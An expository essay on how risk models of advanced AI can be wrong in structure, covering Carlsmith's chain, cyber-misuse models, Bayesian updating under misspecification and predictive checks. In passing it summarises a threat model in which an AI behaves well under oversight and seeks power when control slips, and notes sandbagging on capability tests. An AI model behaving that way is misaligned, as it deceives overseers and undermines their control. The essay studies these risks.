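# How to tell when a risk model of advanced AI is wrong in kind

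## Wrong numbers and wrong structure in a model of AI risk

A risk model of advanced AI describes, in words or numbers, how such AI could lead to harm and how likely that is. The harms range from costlier cybercrime to the end of human control over the future. Nuclear engineers and aviation regulators have long used risk models to decide what to permit before an accident happens, and AI companies now face similar demands. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies to model the systemic risks of their systems. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the best methods.

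A model of AI risk can be wrong in its numbers, for example if it assumes that one cyberattack in ten succeeds when the true figure is one in five. It can also be wrong in kind, because it leaves out the process that matters, such as a certain type of attack. More data on attacks will correct the success rate but will not add the missing type. The data may well make the model's users more confident in it, because the numbers it does contain become more precise.

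### What goes into a risk model

Touzet and colleagues divide risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives each scenario a likelihood and a severity. A risk model may cover many routes to harm, and one that covers a single route is called a threat model.

*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides by Shah, a DeepMind researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), gives the most useful breakdown of a threat model. It asks for a development model, which explains how powerful AI comes about, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. (Below, "risk model" keeps its wider meaning, which covers both.) This division quickly reveals gaps. The old worry about a machine that gathers power and resources in pursuit of one fixed goal includes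 a clear route to disaster but doesn't explain how anyone would come to build such a machine, so nobody can say how likely it is. The idea that language models will grow into powerful general AI describes a development path but no harm, so it suggests no remedy. Shah's own candidate has both parts. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as the start of a pandemic, and the AI adapts competently but no longer does what people want.

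Many threat models are stories without numbers. The *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of such stories, summarises one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a company races ahead with only basic safety measures and trains a single model, "Alex", on human feedback across many tasks. Alex becomes a capable planner and comes to understand its own training. It behaves well while humans are in control and seeks power when their control slips.

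Other authors turn the story into a chain of probabilities and multiply them. The best-known chain, from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), has six steps and runs to 2070. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. First, people become able to build AI systems that plan and understand the value of power (65%). They have strong incentives to do so (80%). Safe versions turn out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%). Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars (65%). This power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power (40%), and that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%.

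For harms that have a track record, analysts can estimate rates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the frequency with which a harmful sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts that each makes in a year. With invented figures, 200 criminal groups that each make 10 attempts, a 1% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success give

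200 × 10 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $10 million a year.

Murray and colleagues get the real inputs largely from experts. They name a task from a standard AI test and ask the experts what value an input would take if that were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve. A computer then draws random values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and expresses the result as expected economic damage per year.

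The last form is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow for the influence of one quantity on another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sketches one for phishing, the sending of malicious emails made to look trustworthy. Some nodes describe the attack, such as the AI's command of language, and others describe the defence, such as the company's mail filter. The arrows lead to a final node, which represents whether an employee opens the email.

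A network of this kind learns by Bayes' rule, and a small invented case is enough to show how. Before looking at this month's figures, an analyst gives a probability of 20% to the hypothesis that criminals are sending AI-written emails to a company's staff. That is the prior. Staff then open malicious emails unusually often. The analyst reckons that such a month has a probability of 60% if the hypothesis is true and 15% if it is false. The ratio of those two numbers, here 4, is the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, and the rule is

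posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 1 to 4 become odds of 4 to 4, so the posterior, the probability after seeing the data, is 50%.

### When no setting of the numbers is right

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, such as the 20%, 60% and 15% in the phishing case and the six percentages in Carlsmith's chain. Its structure is everything that stays the same when those numbers change, including which nodes exist and which arrows join them. In Carlsmith's chain, the structure includes the number of links, six, and the requirement that all of them hold.

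Formally, a model is a family of probability distributions p(x | θ) for the data x, one for each setting θ of the parameters. Parameter error means that some setting matches the process that produces the data, but the modeller has picked a different one. Enough data of the right sort will then move the estimate towards the correct setting. Misspecification, or being wrong in kind, means that no setting matches. Nearly every model is strictly misspecified, because every model simplifies, but misspecification only matters where it changes an answer that somebody means to act on.

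Testing a model's numbers is easily mistaken for testing the model. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is decent evidence that a specialist can spot a bad number in this field, but no evidence that the model used the right quantities.

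A model may leave out a route to harm. Suppose attackers have two independent routes in, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Modellers can add a "leak" term for all the routes they have not thought of, which is a small numerical version of the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list. A leak of 10% would raise the total to 27%. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have surely not included every path. They also narrowed down 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, partly by asking which had been common in the past. They concede that this favours familiar attacks, but argue that novel ones will make up little of the risk over the next twelve months. That may be true, but the same argument would not support a ten-year forecast. Carlsmith adds a percentage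 point or two by hand for scenarios outside his six premises, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes the general point that doubt about which states of the world are possible affects any estimate of AI catastrophe.

Such estimates can be too low if the model leaves out an attack, but they can just as easily be too high if it leaves out the defenders' response. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper describes many current models as lower bounds because they cover only part of the possible harms. It also describes most of them as snapshots in which the defenders do not respond.

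A model may use the wrong variables. For years it was reasonable to assume that complex attacks came from skilled attackers, so a model could derive everything else from the attacker's skill. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from 2025 that contradict this assumption. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. By November, Anthropic had found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had left 80 to 90% of the tactical work of an espionage campaign to AI. Measuring human skill more accurately would not fix a model built on it, because the model now needs a different variable, something like the autonomy of the attacker's software. Jackson and colleagues also note that many networks record each step of an attack as a success or a failure, so they cannot represent a partial success.

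The model may also treat linked steps as independent. This fault can be hard to notice because every number in the model can still be correct.

### Five steps at fifty per cent

Suppose an attack requires five different skills, and testers have examined a hundred AI systems for each skill separately. Fifty systems pass each test. How many could carry out the whole attack?

If passing one test has nothing to do with passing another, about three of the 100 systems will pass all five (100 × 0.5⁵). If a single underlying cause, such as a system's general ability, decides all five results, the same fifty systems will pass every test. In intermediate cases, the common cause affects the results without fully deciding them. The table assumes that half of the systems are strong and half are weak, and that the results are independent within each half.

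| Strong system's chance on each test | Weak system's chance on each test | Systems passing any given test | Systems passing all five | Systems passing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 16% | 84% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The middle column is the same in every row, so testers could examine ten thousand systems instead of a hundred, measure each pass rate to a decimal place, and be no closer to knowing which row describes their systems. Even a weak common cause can have a large effect. In the 70/30 row, a system that passes one test has a 58% chance of passing the next instead of 50%, and that nearly triples the share of systems that can do everything.

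In the last column, any one of five routes would be enough for disaster, so wrongly treating the routes as independent overstates the risk, at worst giving 97% when the true figure is 50%. The same assumption understates the risk when the harm requires every step.

Changing the independent model's numbers would not fix it. To give a 50% chance of passing all five tests, the model would need a pass rate of about 87% for each test, and every one of those individual rates would be wrong. When a model is misspecified, a modeller can often tune its numbers until the headline figure fits, but only by making the fit worse elsewhere. A check for misspecification should therefore compare the model's other figures with the data too.

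Multiplying probabilities is valid even when the steps depend heavily on one another, provided that each probability is conditional on the steps before it. In the 80/20 row the right factors are 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, and their product is the correct 16%. Carlsmith's factors are conditional, and so are the step probabilities of Murray and colleagues. But people have to supply these numbers, and it takes effort to imagine a world in which three alarming things have already happened and judge how likely the fourth is there. The *Threat Model Literature Review* lists a related worry about Carlsmith's chain, which is that few people are calibrated well enough to put a step near 100%, so a long chain may make the total too low.

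There is good reason to expect common causes in real AI systems. The workshop paper notes that most current models assume independent parameters and calls the assumption "rarely justified", since a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, though, because the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Murray and colleagues can represent a shared cause as an extra node above the steps it affects, but they leave some links out. For example, they do not let the number of attackers rise with the chance of success, though one would expect success to attract imitators. They also name a common cause that would affect all of their models. Every estimate starts from tests of what an AI system can do, so if the testers fail to draw out its full ability, or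 the system deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), every estimate will be too low.

### Has anyone been checking the structure?

Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* examined uncertainty about the numerical inputs to models of AI risk and promised a second essay about their structure. The second essay, an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people debate how to do the most good. Bates, who had taught model-building in health economics, searched the forum and two neighbouring sites for formal models of AI risk. The search found many methods for setting parameters, including expert surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with biological brains, but only one fully published structure, Carlsmith's chain.

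The new version changes a single assumption. Carlsmith's chain gives the probability that a series of things goes wrong by 2070, but it doesn't model when each one happens, so it cannot represent a solution to the alignment problem that arrives while the series is under way. The new version turns the chain into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and a solution to alignment. Whichever comes first rules out the others. Thousands of simulated races used dates drawn at random from the answers to a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The probabilities of the individual steps stayed fixed at the survey averages, so any change in the result had to come from the structure.

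A chain model in Carlsmith's style, using the survey's answers, gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The race model, which compares when catastrophe and a solution to alignment would arrive, gave 6.7%, about a third less. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, a few years too late. But about a fifth of the answers put the solution strictly before the catastrophe, and the race model gives a lower risk because it counts them. The race model can also show how the risk depends on when powerful AI is invented, which the chain model cannot. Moving the invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

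The author concluded from this that work on the parameters of AI risk had outpaced work on its structure. A self-described non-expert could change the headline figure by a third with one borrowed idea, which suggested that few people had examined the structure closely.

I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ 

a fair conclusion about neglect, and weaker support for the figure of 6.7%. The race treats the solution to alignment as a single event that removes the risk at a stroke. The author admits that some of the survey questions were ambiguous, and much of the probability that left the AI column went to other disasters instead of to survival. A third is also not much beside the disagreements over parameters: change either of Carlsmith's 40% entries to 80% and the total doubles. Structural criticism can push the estimate up as well. The AI researcher Nate Soares objected that Carlsmith's chain makes catastrophe the narrow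 target, which six things must line up to hit, when one could as well list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. And the field has moved since the search, with the scenario models and Bayesian networks of 2025 and 2026 offering structures that the forum's author did not have.

### No catastrophe to test against

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against the record of past floods. AI catastrophe has no such record, and, as the workshop paper notes, waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model.

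Years without a catastrophe also do little to show which model is right. Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of human control at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 99% under the first model and 97% under the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. After ten such years the ratio is only about 1.23, so someone who started out thinking the two models equally likely would give the first a 55% chance of being the right one.

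Smaller harms do leave records. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no rise, the modellers should review both their parameter estimates and their choice of variables. That is sensible, but the failed prediction alone doesn't show which is wrong, and a modeller who is attached to the structure will adjust the estimates. Controlled studies of how much an AI system helps a novice attacker give cleaner data, but usually on only one or a few steps. In the table of five tests, the results for each skill taken separately are the same in every row. To tell the rows apart, testers would have to follow the same system through all five tests.

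## How Bayesian updating grows confident in a false model

Bayes' rule moves probability between the hypotheses on a list. In the phishing example, the list had two entries, that criminals were sending AI-written emails and that they were not, so one of them had to be true. On most lists, every hypothesis could be false. If they all are, the rule still compares them with one another, and enough data will usually make one of them almost certain.

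### Which false hypothesis wins

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. Write P(y) for the true probability of an outcome y, and Q(y) for the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes and the logarithm is natural. This is the log-likelihood that the hypothesis loses per observation, on average, by differing from the truth. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that actually happens.

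Each new observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, which means that it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. Over many independent observations the average addition approaches the difference between the two divergences. For hypotheses A and B and n observations,

log odds of A over B ≈ log prior odds + n × [D(P‖B) − D(P‖A)].

The formula doesn't require the truth, P, to be on the list.

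Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the theorem in terms of divergence. The posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided that the learner's own actions do not affect the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models that no finite set of parameters can describe. The truth has zero divergence, so the posterior concentrates on it if it is among the hypotheses. Otherwise, the probability of the least bad hypothesis still approaches 100%.

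### Eight hundred to one on a false rate

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a test network in half of its attempts. One group of analysts puts the rate at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.6. Nobody considers any other value, and the two start out equally likely. The divergences are

- for 0.3: 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) = 0.087
- for 0.6: 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) = 0.020

The difference is 0.0668 per attempt, so after 100 attempts the expected log odds in favour of 0.6 are 6.68, or odds of about 800 to 1 (e^6.68). Counting successes and failures gives the same answer. Each success doubles the odds on 0.6 (0.6/0.3), and each failure multiplies them by 4/7 (0.4/0.7), so a success and a failure together multiply them by 8/7. Fifty of each multiply them by (8/7)^50, or about 800. The posterior probability of 0.6 is now 99.9%, even though 0.6 is false and, in this case, overstates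 the danger. After 1,000 attempts with 500 successes, the odds are about 10^29 to 1.

Luck can reverse the result in a short run. About 14% of runs of 100 attempts have 44 successes or fewer, and in those the posterior favours 0.3. With 40 successes, it favours 0.3 by about 350 to 1.

If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a true rate of 0.5 and hypotheses of only 0.2 and 0.8. Each success multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four, and each failure divides them by four. A split of 55 to 45, which is common for a fair coin, therefore turns even odds into odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. More than a third of runs of 100 end with odds at least that extreme in either direction, although the data give no real reason to prefer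 either hypothesis.

Agreement between analysts does not guard against a false model if they all consider the same list of hypotheses. Suppose two analysts consider only success rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The first favours 0.3 by 10 to 1, and the second favours 0.6 by 10 to 1. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, both favour 0.6, the first by 79 to 1 and the second by about 7,900 to 1. An outsider would see two experts who had disagreed until the evidence persuaded one of them. The same could happen to several safety teams that fit one shared threat model to the same incident reports.

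Letting the rate take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only two values, fixes this example but not the five tests of the previous section. Suppose half of the systems pass all five tests and half pass none, and the model treats the tests as independent, with a free pass rate for each. After 10,000 systems, the posterior for every pass rate is 50%, give or take half a percentage point. The model then predicts, with hardly any uncertainty, that 3% of systems will pass all five, when the true figure is 50%. Even at its best setting, the model's divergence from the truth is log 16, or about 2.8, per system, more than a hundred times that of the false rate of 0.6. The posterior doesn't show this error because it only measures how well settings fit relative to each other, and no setting fits better.

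The hypothesis with the lowest divergence from the truth can also be further off than its rivals on the number that matters. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the parameter value with the lowest divergence generally has no real-world interpretation, though in some models a feature such as the mean is still correct. In risk models, common events dominate the divergence. Say that 60% of an agent's runs are harmless, 39% cause minor damage and 1% cause severe damage. Hypothesis A gives 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, and hypothesis B gives 50%, 49% and 1%. A's probability of severe damage is ten times too low and B's is correct, but A has the lower divergence, at 0.014 against 0.020. After 1,000 runs, the expected log odds favour A by about 500 to 1.

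The width of the posterior can be wrong too. In *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2023) estimated the average of some numbers with a model that fixed the standard deviation at 1 when the true value was 5. They drew six independent datasets of 100 observations. Five of the six 95% intervals missed the true average, and many pairs of posteriors hardly overlapped. They prove that two valid 95% intervals from independent datasets must overlap at least 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). By their formula, the intervals in this example overlap only 42% of the time, and collecting more data doesn't help because the intervals shrink as fast as the estimates converge. This suggests that a team with enough data can easily check a model by fitting it separately to two halves of the data and seeing whether the results conflict. Ten people can agree about one dataset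 even when the model is wrong, but conflicting results from independent halves are evidence against it.

### Easy data that ruin a regression

In the examples so far, the posterior concentrates on the best hypothesis on the list, or one of the best, with enough data. But Grünwald and van Ommen found that it can concentrate on much worse ones for a long time.

The experiment used regression, which fits a curve to points in order to predict y from x. The candidates were polynomials of degree 0 (a flat line) to 50, and all of them assumed that the points scatter around the curve by the same amount everywhere. To generate each data point, the computer tossed a fair coin. On heads it drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus some noise. On tails it placed the point exactly at (0, 0). The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, which was among the candidates and had a substantial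 prior probability, so the candidates were wrong only in assuming equal scatter.

Although the points at the origin lie exactly on the right line, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree as the data accumulated, and after 100 points the average curve fit the flat line poorly. The same thing happened when Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the powers of x with 50 separate predictors, of which only four mattered. Up to about 100 observations, the squared prediction error was roughly three times that of the best candidate, and the posterior overstated how accurate its predictions were. It eventually recovered, but this took longer with 100 predictors than with 50, and the results suggest that it might never recover with an unlimited number. Extra predictors did no harm when the data satisfied the equal-noise assumption.

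This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over candidates. No single candidate can have small noise at the origin and large noise elsewhere, but a mixture of many complicated curves can come close to that. The mixture gains so much log-likelihood on the easy points that its total score beats even that of the best single candidate, despite having the wrong curve everywhere else. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the model and prior were right, the mixture would beat a candidate drawn from the prior by K or more units of log-likelihood with a probability of at most e^−K. By about the ninetieth observation, the mixture's lead had passed 30 units, which puts the bound below e^−30, or less than one in ten trillion. Anyone tracking that lead would have known that something was wrong, even while the posterior favoured the wrong curves.

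Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause problems, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on Berk's theorem for samples of realistic size. It also shows that adding more candidate models can make the problem worse if they all share the same false assumption.

### Slowing the learning down

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less weight. The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

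p(θ | x, η) ∝ p(θ) × p(x | θ)^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 it equals the prior. With η = 0.4, a hundred independent observations count as much as forty.

Choosing η is difficult, and their algorithm, SafeBayes, does it by testing predictions in sequence. The analyst picks a range of candidate rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to nearly zero. For each rate, the algorithm goes through the data in order. Before each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations alone. It then calculates each hypothesis θ's loss on the new observation, −log p(xᵢ | θ), averages these losses over the posterior, and adds the average to a running total. The algorithm selects the rate with the smallest total.

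SafeBayes averages the losses of the separate hypotheses instead of scoring their averaged prediction. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69 whatever happens next, while the two hypotheses' own losses average 0.92. Ordinary Bayesian scoring uses the lower figure, so it gives a good score to a mixture of bad hypotheses whose errors cancel out, which is what went wrong in the regression. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by ordinary scoring, it came out close to 1 and predictions did not improve. When they used SafeBayes, η came out at about 0.4 and predictions were good. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in most of their tests, and sometimes better.

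A lower learning rate helps when the list contains a good predictor that the ordinary posterior fails to find, but it does much less when the list contains no good predictor. In the example of 0.3 against 0.6, a rate of 0.4 reduces the odds after 100 attempts from 800 to 1 to about 14 to 1, but after 1,000 attempts the odds rise to about 400 billion to 1. SafeBayes wouldn't even slow the learning here, at least on average, because 0.6 is the better predictor and settling on it quickly keeps the total low.

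Later work has narrowed the claims for tempering. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that once a posterior has concentrated, the learning rate makes almost no difference to its predictions, and that tempering does not correct overconfident predictions from a wrong model. This is compatible with the regression result, because the damage there occurred before the posterior had concentrated. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the rate. All four worked in some examples, but in others the model was too badly wrong for any of them to work. A method that tunes the rate directly, so that 95% intervals contain the target 95% of the time, tended to do best by that standard.

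The choice of learning rate can also fail without anyone noticing. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, studied a rule that takes the smallest rate at which a predictive check finds no misfit. For a standard regression with unknown noise and an uninformative prior, Le proved that the chosen rate depends on the number of observations and predictors but not on the data themselves, so an analyst could calculate it before collecting any data. In simulations, the resulting 90% intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from choosing the rate on held-out data.

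### Resampling as a warning sign

Huggins and Miller remedy contradictory posteriors by imitating the arrival of fresh data. A computer draws N observations with replacement from the original N, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the ordinary posterior for this new dataset, repeats the process 50 or 100 times, and averages the results to get the bagged posterior. In the example with the wrong standard deviation, all six bagged intervals contained the true average.

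For the agent with 50 successes in 100 attempts, about 14% of the resampled datasets contain 44 successes or fewer and so favour 0.3. Averaging over all the resampled datasets lowers the probability of the false rate 0.6 from 99.9% to about 85%, which better reflects how easily another 100 attempts could have favoured 0.3. But after 1,000 attempts with 500 successes, the bagged probability of 0.6 is also above 99.9%.

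The bagged posterior also yields a diagnostic, which Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, call the model-data mismatch index. Let v be the variance of some quantity under the ordinary posterior and v* its variance under the bagged one. For large samples the index simplifies to

index = 1 − 2v / v*.

If the model is right, resampling adds about as much variance as the posterior already had, so v* is about 2v and the index is near 0. The index is positive, up to 1, when the ordinary posterior is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. If v* is smaller than v, the index is undefined, which is a sign of either a severe mismatch or a posterior with an awkward shape, such as several peaks. In the example with the wrong standard deviation, v is 0.01 and v* is about 0.26, so the index is 0.92.

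The answer depends on which quantity the analyst examines. In the all-or-nothing version of the five tests, the index for each separate pass rate is 0, because the model gets the uncertainty of each rate right. The index for the probability of passing all five is about 0.67. Huggins and Miller computed the index for one parameter at a time in their regression simulations, and that approach would miss this fault. A safety team should compute it for the headline risk as well.

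An alarm also doesn't show what is wrong with the model. In those simulations, the index was undefined when the model assumed a straight line and the true relationship was curved, but it was also often undefined when the structure was right and the prior was too strong. Bagging is at least practical, since it needs only repeated runs of the ordinary calculation, whereas Huggins and Miller think SafeBayes needs too much computation for anything but simple models and very small datasets. Bagging is most useful when the model estimates a meaningful quantity but overstates the precision.

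### Why no repair adds a hypothesis

Tempering and bagging change how much weight the data carry but leave the list of hypotheses unchanged. Grünwald and van Ommen write that a lower learning rate cannot be expected to improve the model of reality, "because we still employ the same model", and that a large gap between predictions and observations often calls for a new model.

Suppose one analyst had listed the true rate of 0.5 with a prior of one in a million and split the remaining probability evenly between 0.3 and 0.6. After 1,000 attempts with 500 successes, the likelihood ratio of 0.5 to 0.6 is about 730 million, so the posterior odds would favor 0.5 by more than 1,000 to 1. An unlisted hypothesis has a prior of zero, and its probability stays at zero at every learning rate and in every resampled dataset.

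## Comparing real data with data the model simulates

An analyst can notice that every hypothesis on the list is false without knowing which true one is missing. A probabilistic model can simulate datasets, and if the real data look nothing like them, something in the model is wrong. Statisticians call this comparison a predictive check. Unlike a likelihood ratio, which compares two models, it compares a single model with the data.

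### From the prior check to the posterior check

The statistician George Box set out the idea in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A prior p(θ) and a likelihood p(y | θ) together imply a probability for every possible dataset y:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

This is the prior predictive distribution. Box used it to criticise the model and used the posterior to estimate the parameters. Bailey and Box (1980) say in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* that an analyst should rely on the posterior only after a check against the predictive distribution has failed to discredit the model.

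To run a prior predictive check, the analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset of the same size as the real one, and computes a test statistic from it. A test statistic is a number that captures some feature of the data, such as the largest monthly count. The analyst repeats these steps thousands of times, then checks whether the statistic for the real data is typical of the simulated ones.

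Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, drew the parameters from the posterior instead. The posterior predictive check has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the real data y, which gives the posterior p(θ | y).
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
3. Use it to simulate a replicated dataset, y_rep, of the same size as y.
4. Compute the test statistic T(y_rep).
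5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and compare the results with T(y).

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of replicated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

A p-value near 0 means the model rarely produces a value of T as large as the one in the real data, and a p-value near 1 means it rarely produces one as small. The p-value is not the probability that the model is true. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) lets T depend on the parameters as well as the data, so an analyst can check, for example, how far the points lie from each fitted curve.

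### Twelve incidents in one month

Suppose a company records these numbers of AI-related security incidents over ten months:

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 12, 0, 1, 0, 0.

The risk model assumes that incidents arrive independently at a constant rate λ, so the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. The prior on λ is Gamma(1,1), which has a mean of one incident a month and puts only 5% of its probability above three. Updating a gamma prior on a Poisson rate adds the number of incidents to its first parameter and the number of months to its second. With 14 incidents in ten months, the posterior is Gamma(15,11), which has a mean of 1.36 and a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.1.

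If the analyst checks the mean, the model looks fine. The real mean is 1.4 incidents a month, and 47% of replicated datasets have a mean at least that high.

The largest month is another matter. Averaging the Poisson distribution over the posterior gives the probability of k incidents in a single month,

Pr(k) = C(k + 14, k) × (11/12)¹⁵ × (1/12)ᵏ,

where C(k + 14, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from k + 14. For 12 or more incidents these probabilities add up to 3.5 in ten million, so the chance of at least one such month in ten is about 3.5 in a million. Someone who simulated ten thousand datasets would probably not see a single one.

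Changing the rate does not fix the model. At five incidents a month, there is a tolerable 5% chance of seeing a month with 12 or more incidents within ten months. But at that rate, the chance of seven or more empty months, which is what the company had, is less than one in ten trillion. A rate low enough to explain the quiet months is too low to explain the bad one, and the model uses the same rate for every month.

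Predictive checks before and after fitting can separate an error in kind from an error in the numbers. Suppose the company had instead recorded a hundred incidents in total. A prior predictive check on the total would fail, because the prior gives a total that high only a 0.007% chance. But fitting would raise the rate to about 9, and the posterior check would then give a total that high a 27% chance. The error would be in the numbers, since the prior guess was too low and the data corrected it. With the real record, fitting makes the mismatch worse. The chance of a month with 12 or more incidents is 0.18% under the prior and about 500 times smaller after fitting, because the other nine months rule out the high rates that could have explained such a month.

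We can safely infer from a failed check that the model's structure is wrong only if the prior left the parameters free to fit the data. A prior that tied the rate to 0.1 would make the model fail even a check of the mean, and a better prior would fix this. For this reason, Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, count the prior as part of the model and hold that a check can refute it like any other assumption.

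### What each statistic can find

The same ten months look healthy or hopeless depending on the statistic.

| Test statistic | Real value | Share of replicated datasets with a value at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Total incidents | 14 | 47% |
| Empty months | 7 | 1.8% |
| Last five months minus first five | 12 | 0.16% |
| Largest month | 12 | 0.00035% |

An analyst who looked only at the third row would probably report that incidents are rising, although a single month accounts for the whole difference. So an analyst can detect a fault with a statistic and still misdiagnose it.

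Averages are especially poor at revealing structural faults, because fitting tends to make the model's averages match the real ones. In the earlier example of five tests that every system either passes or fails together, the pass rate for each skill would match the real data. Counting the systems that pass all five would reveal the fault, because about 3 in a hundred would do so in the simulated data and 50 in a hundred in the real data. Gelman and Shalizi mention a worse case from research on social networks, in which some fitted models generated two kinds of network. Both kinds were very different from the real network, but their average matched it on the quantities used in fitting.

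A passed check therefore means little until we know how easily a wrong model could have passed it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have exposed an error if one existed. A check on the total number of incidents is not severe. A check on the month with the most incidents is better, but its severity depends on the length of the record. If one month in a hundred has a burst of incidents, a ten-month record will contain no burst 90% of the time, and a model that leaves out bursts will usually pass. Even if one month in ten has a burst, a ten-month record will contain none 35% of the time.

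Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the analyst should start from a specific error that would spoil a specific inference, and design a statistic sensitive to it. With enough data, any model in social science would fail some check, so they want to learn how a model fails rather than prove that it is false. One of their examples comes from a study by Gelman and a co-author of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. The usual model assumed that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. A graph of the data against the model showed that the old bias predicted the new bias much more strongly in states that had not redrawn their districts. Dropping the assumption of a constant shift changed the answer, showing that redistricting mainly reduced partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

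### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same real data to fit the model and to judge it, so the data the model simulates are likely to resemble the real data even if the model is wrong. In the hypothetical record of a hundred incidents, for example, the fitted rate adjusts to match whatever total was recorded, and with a prior this weak the model can hardly fail a check on that total.

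If a p-value is calibrated, a correct model produces values below 5% in 5% of datasets, below 10% in 10%, and so on. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 50% even when the model is correct, so a value of 10% may be stronger evidence against the model than a calibrated p-value of 10% would be.

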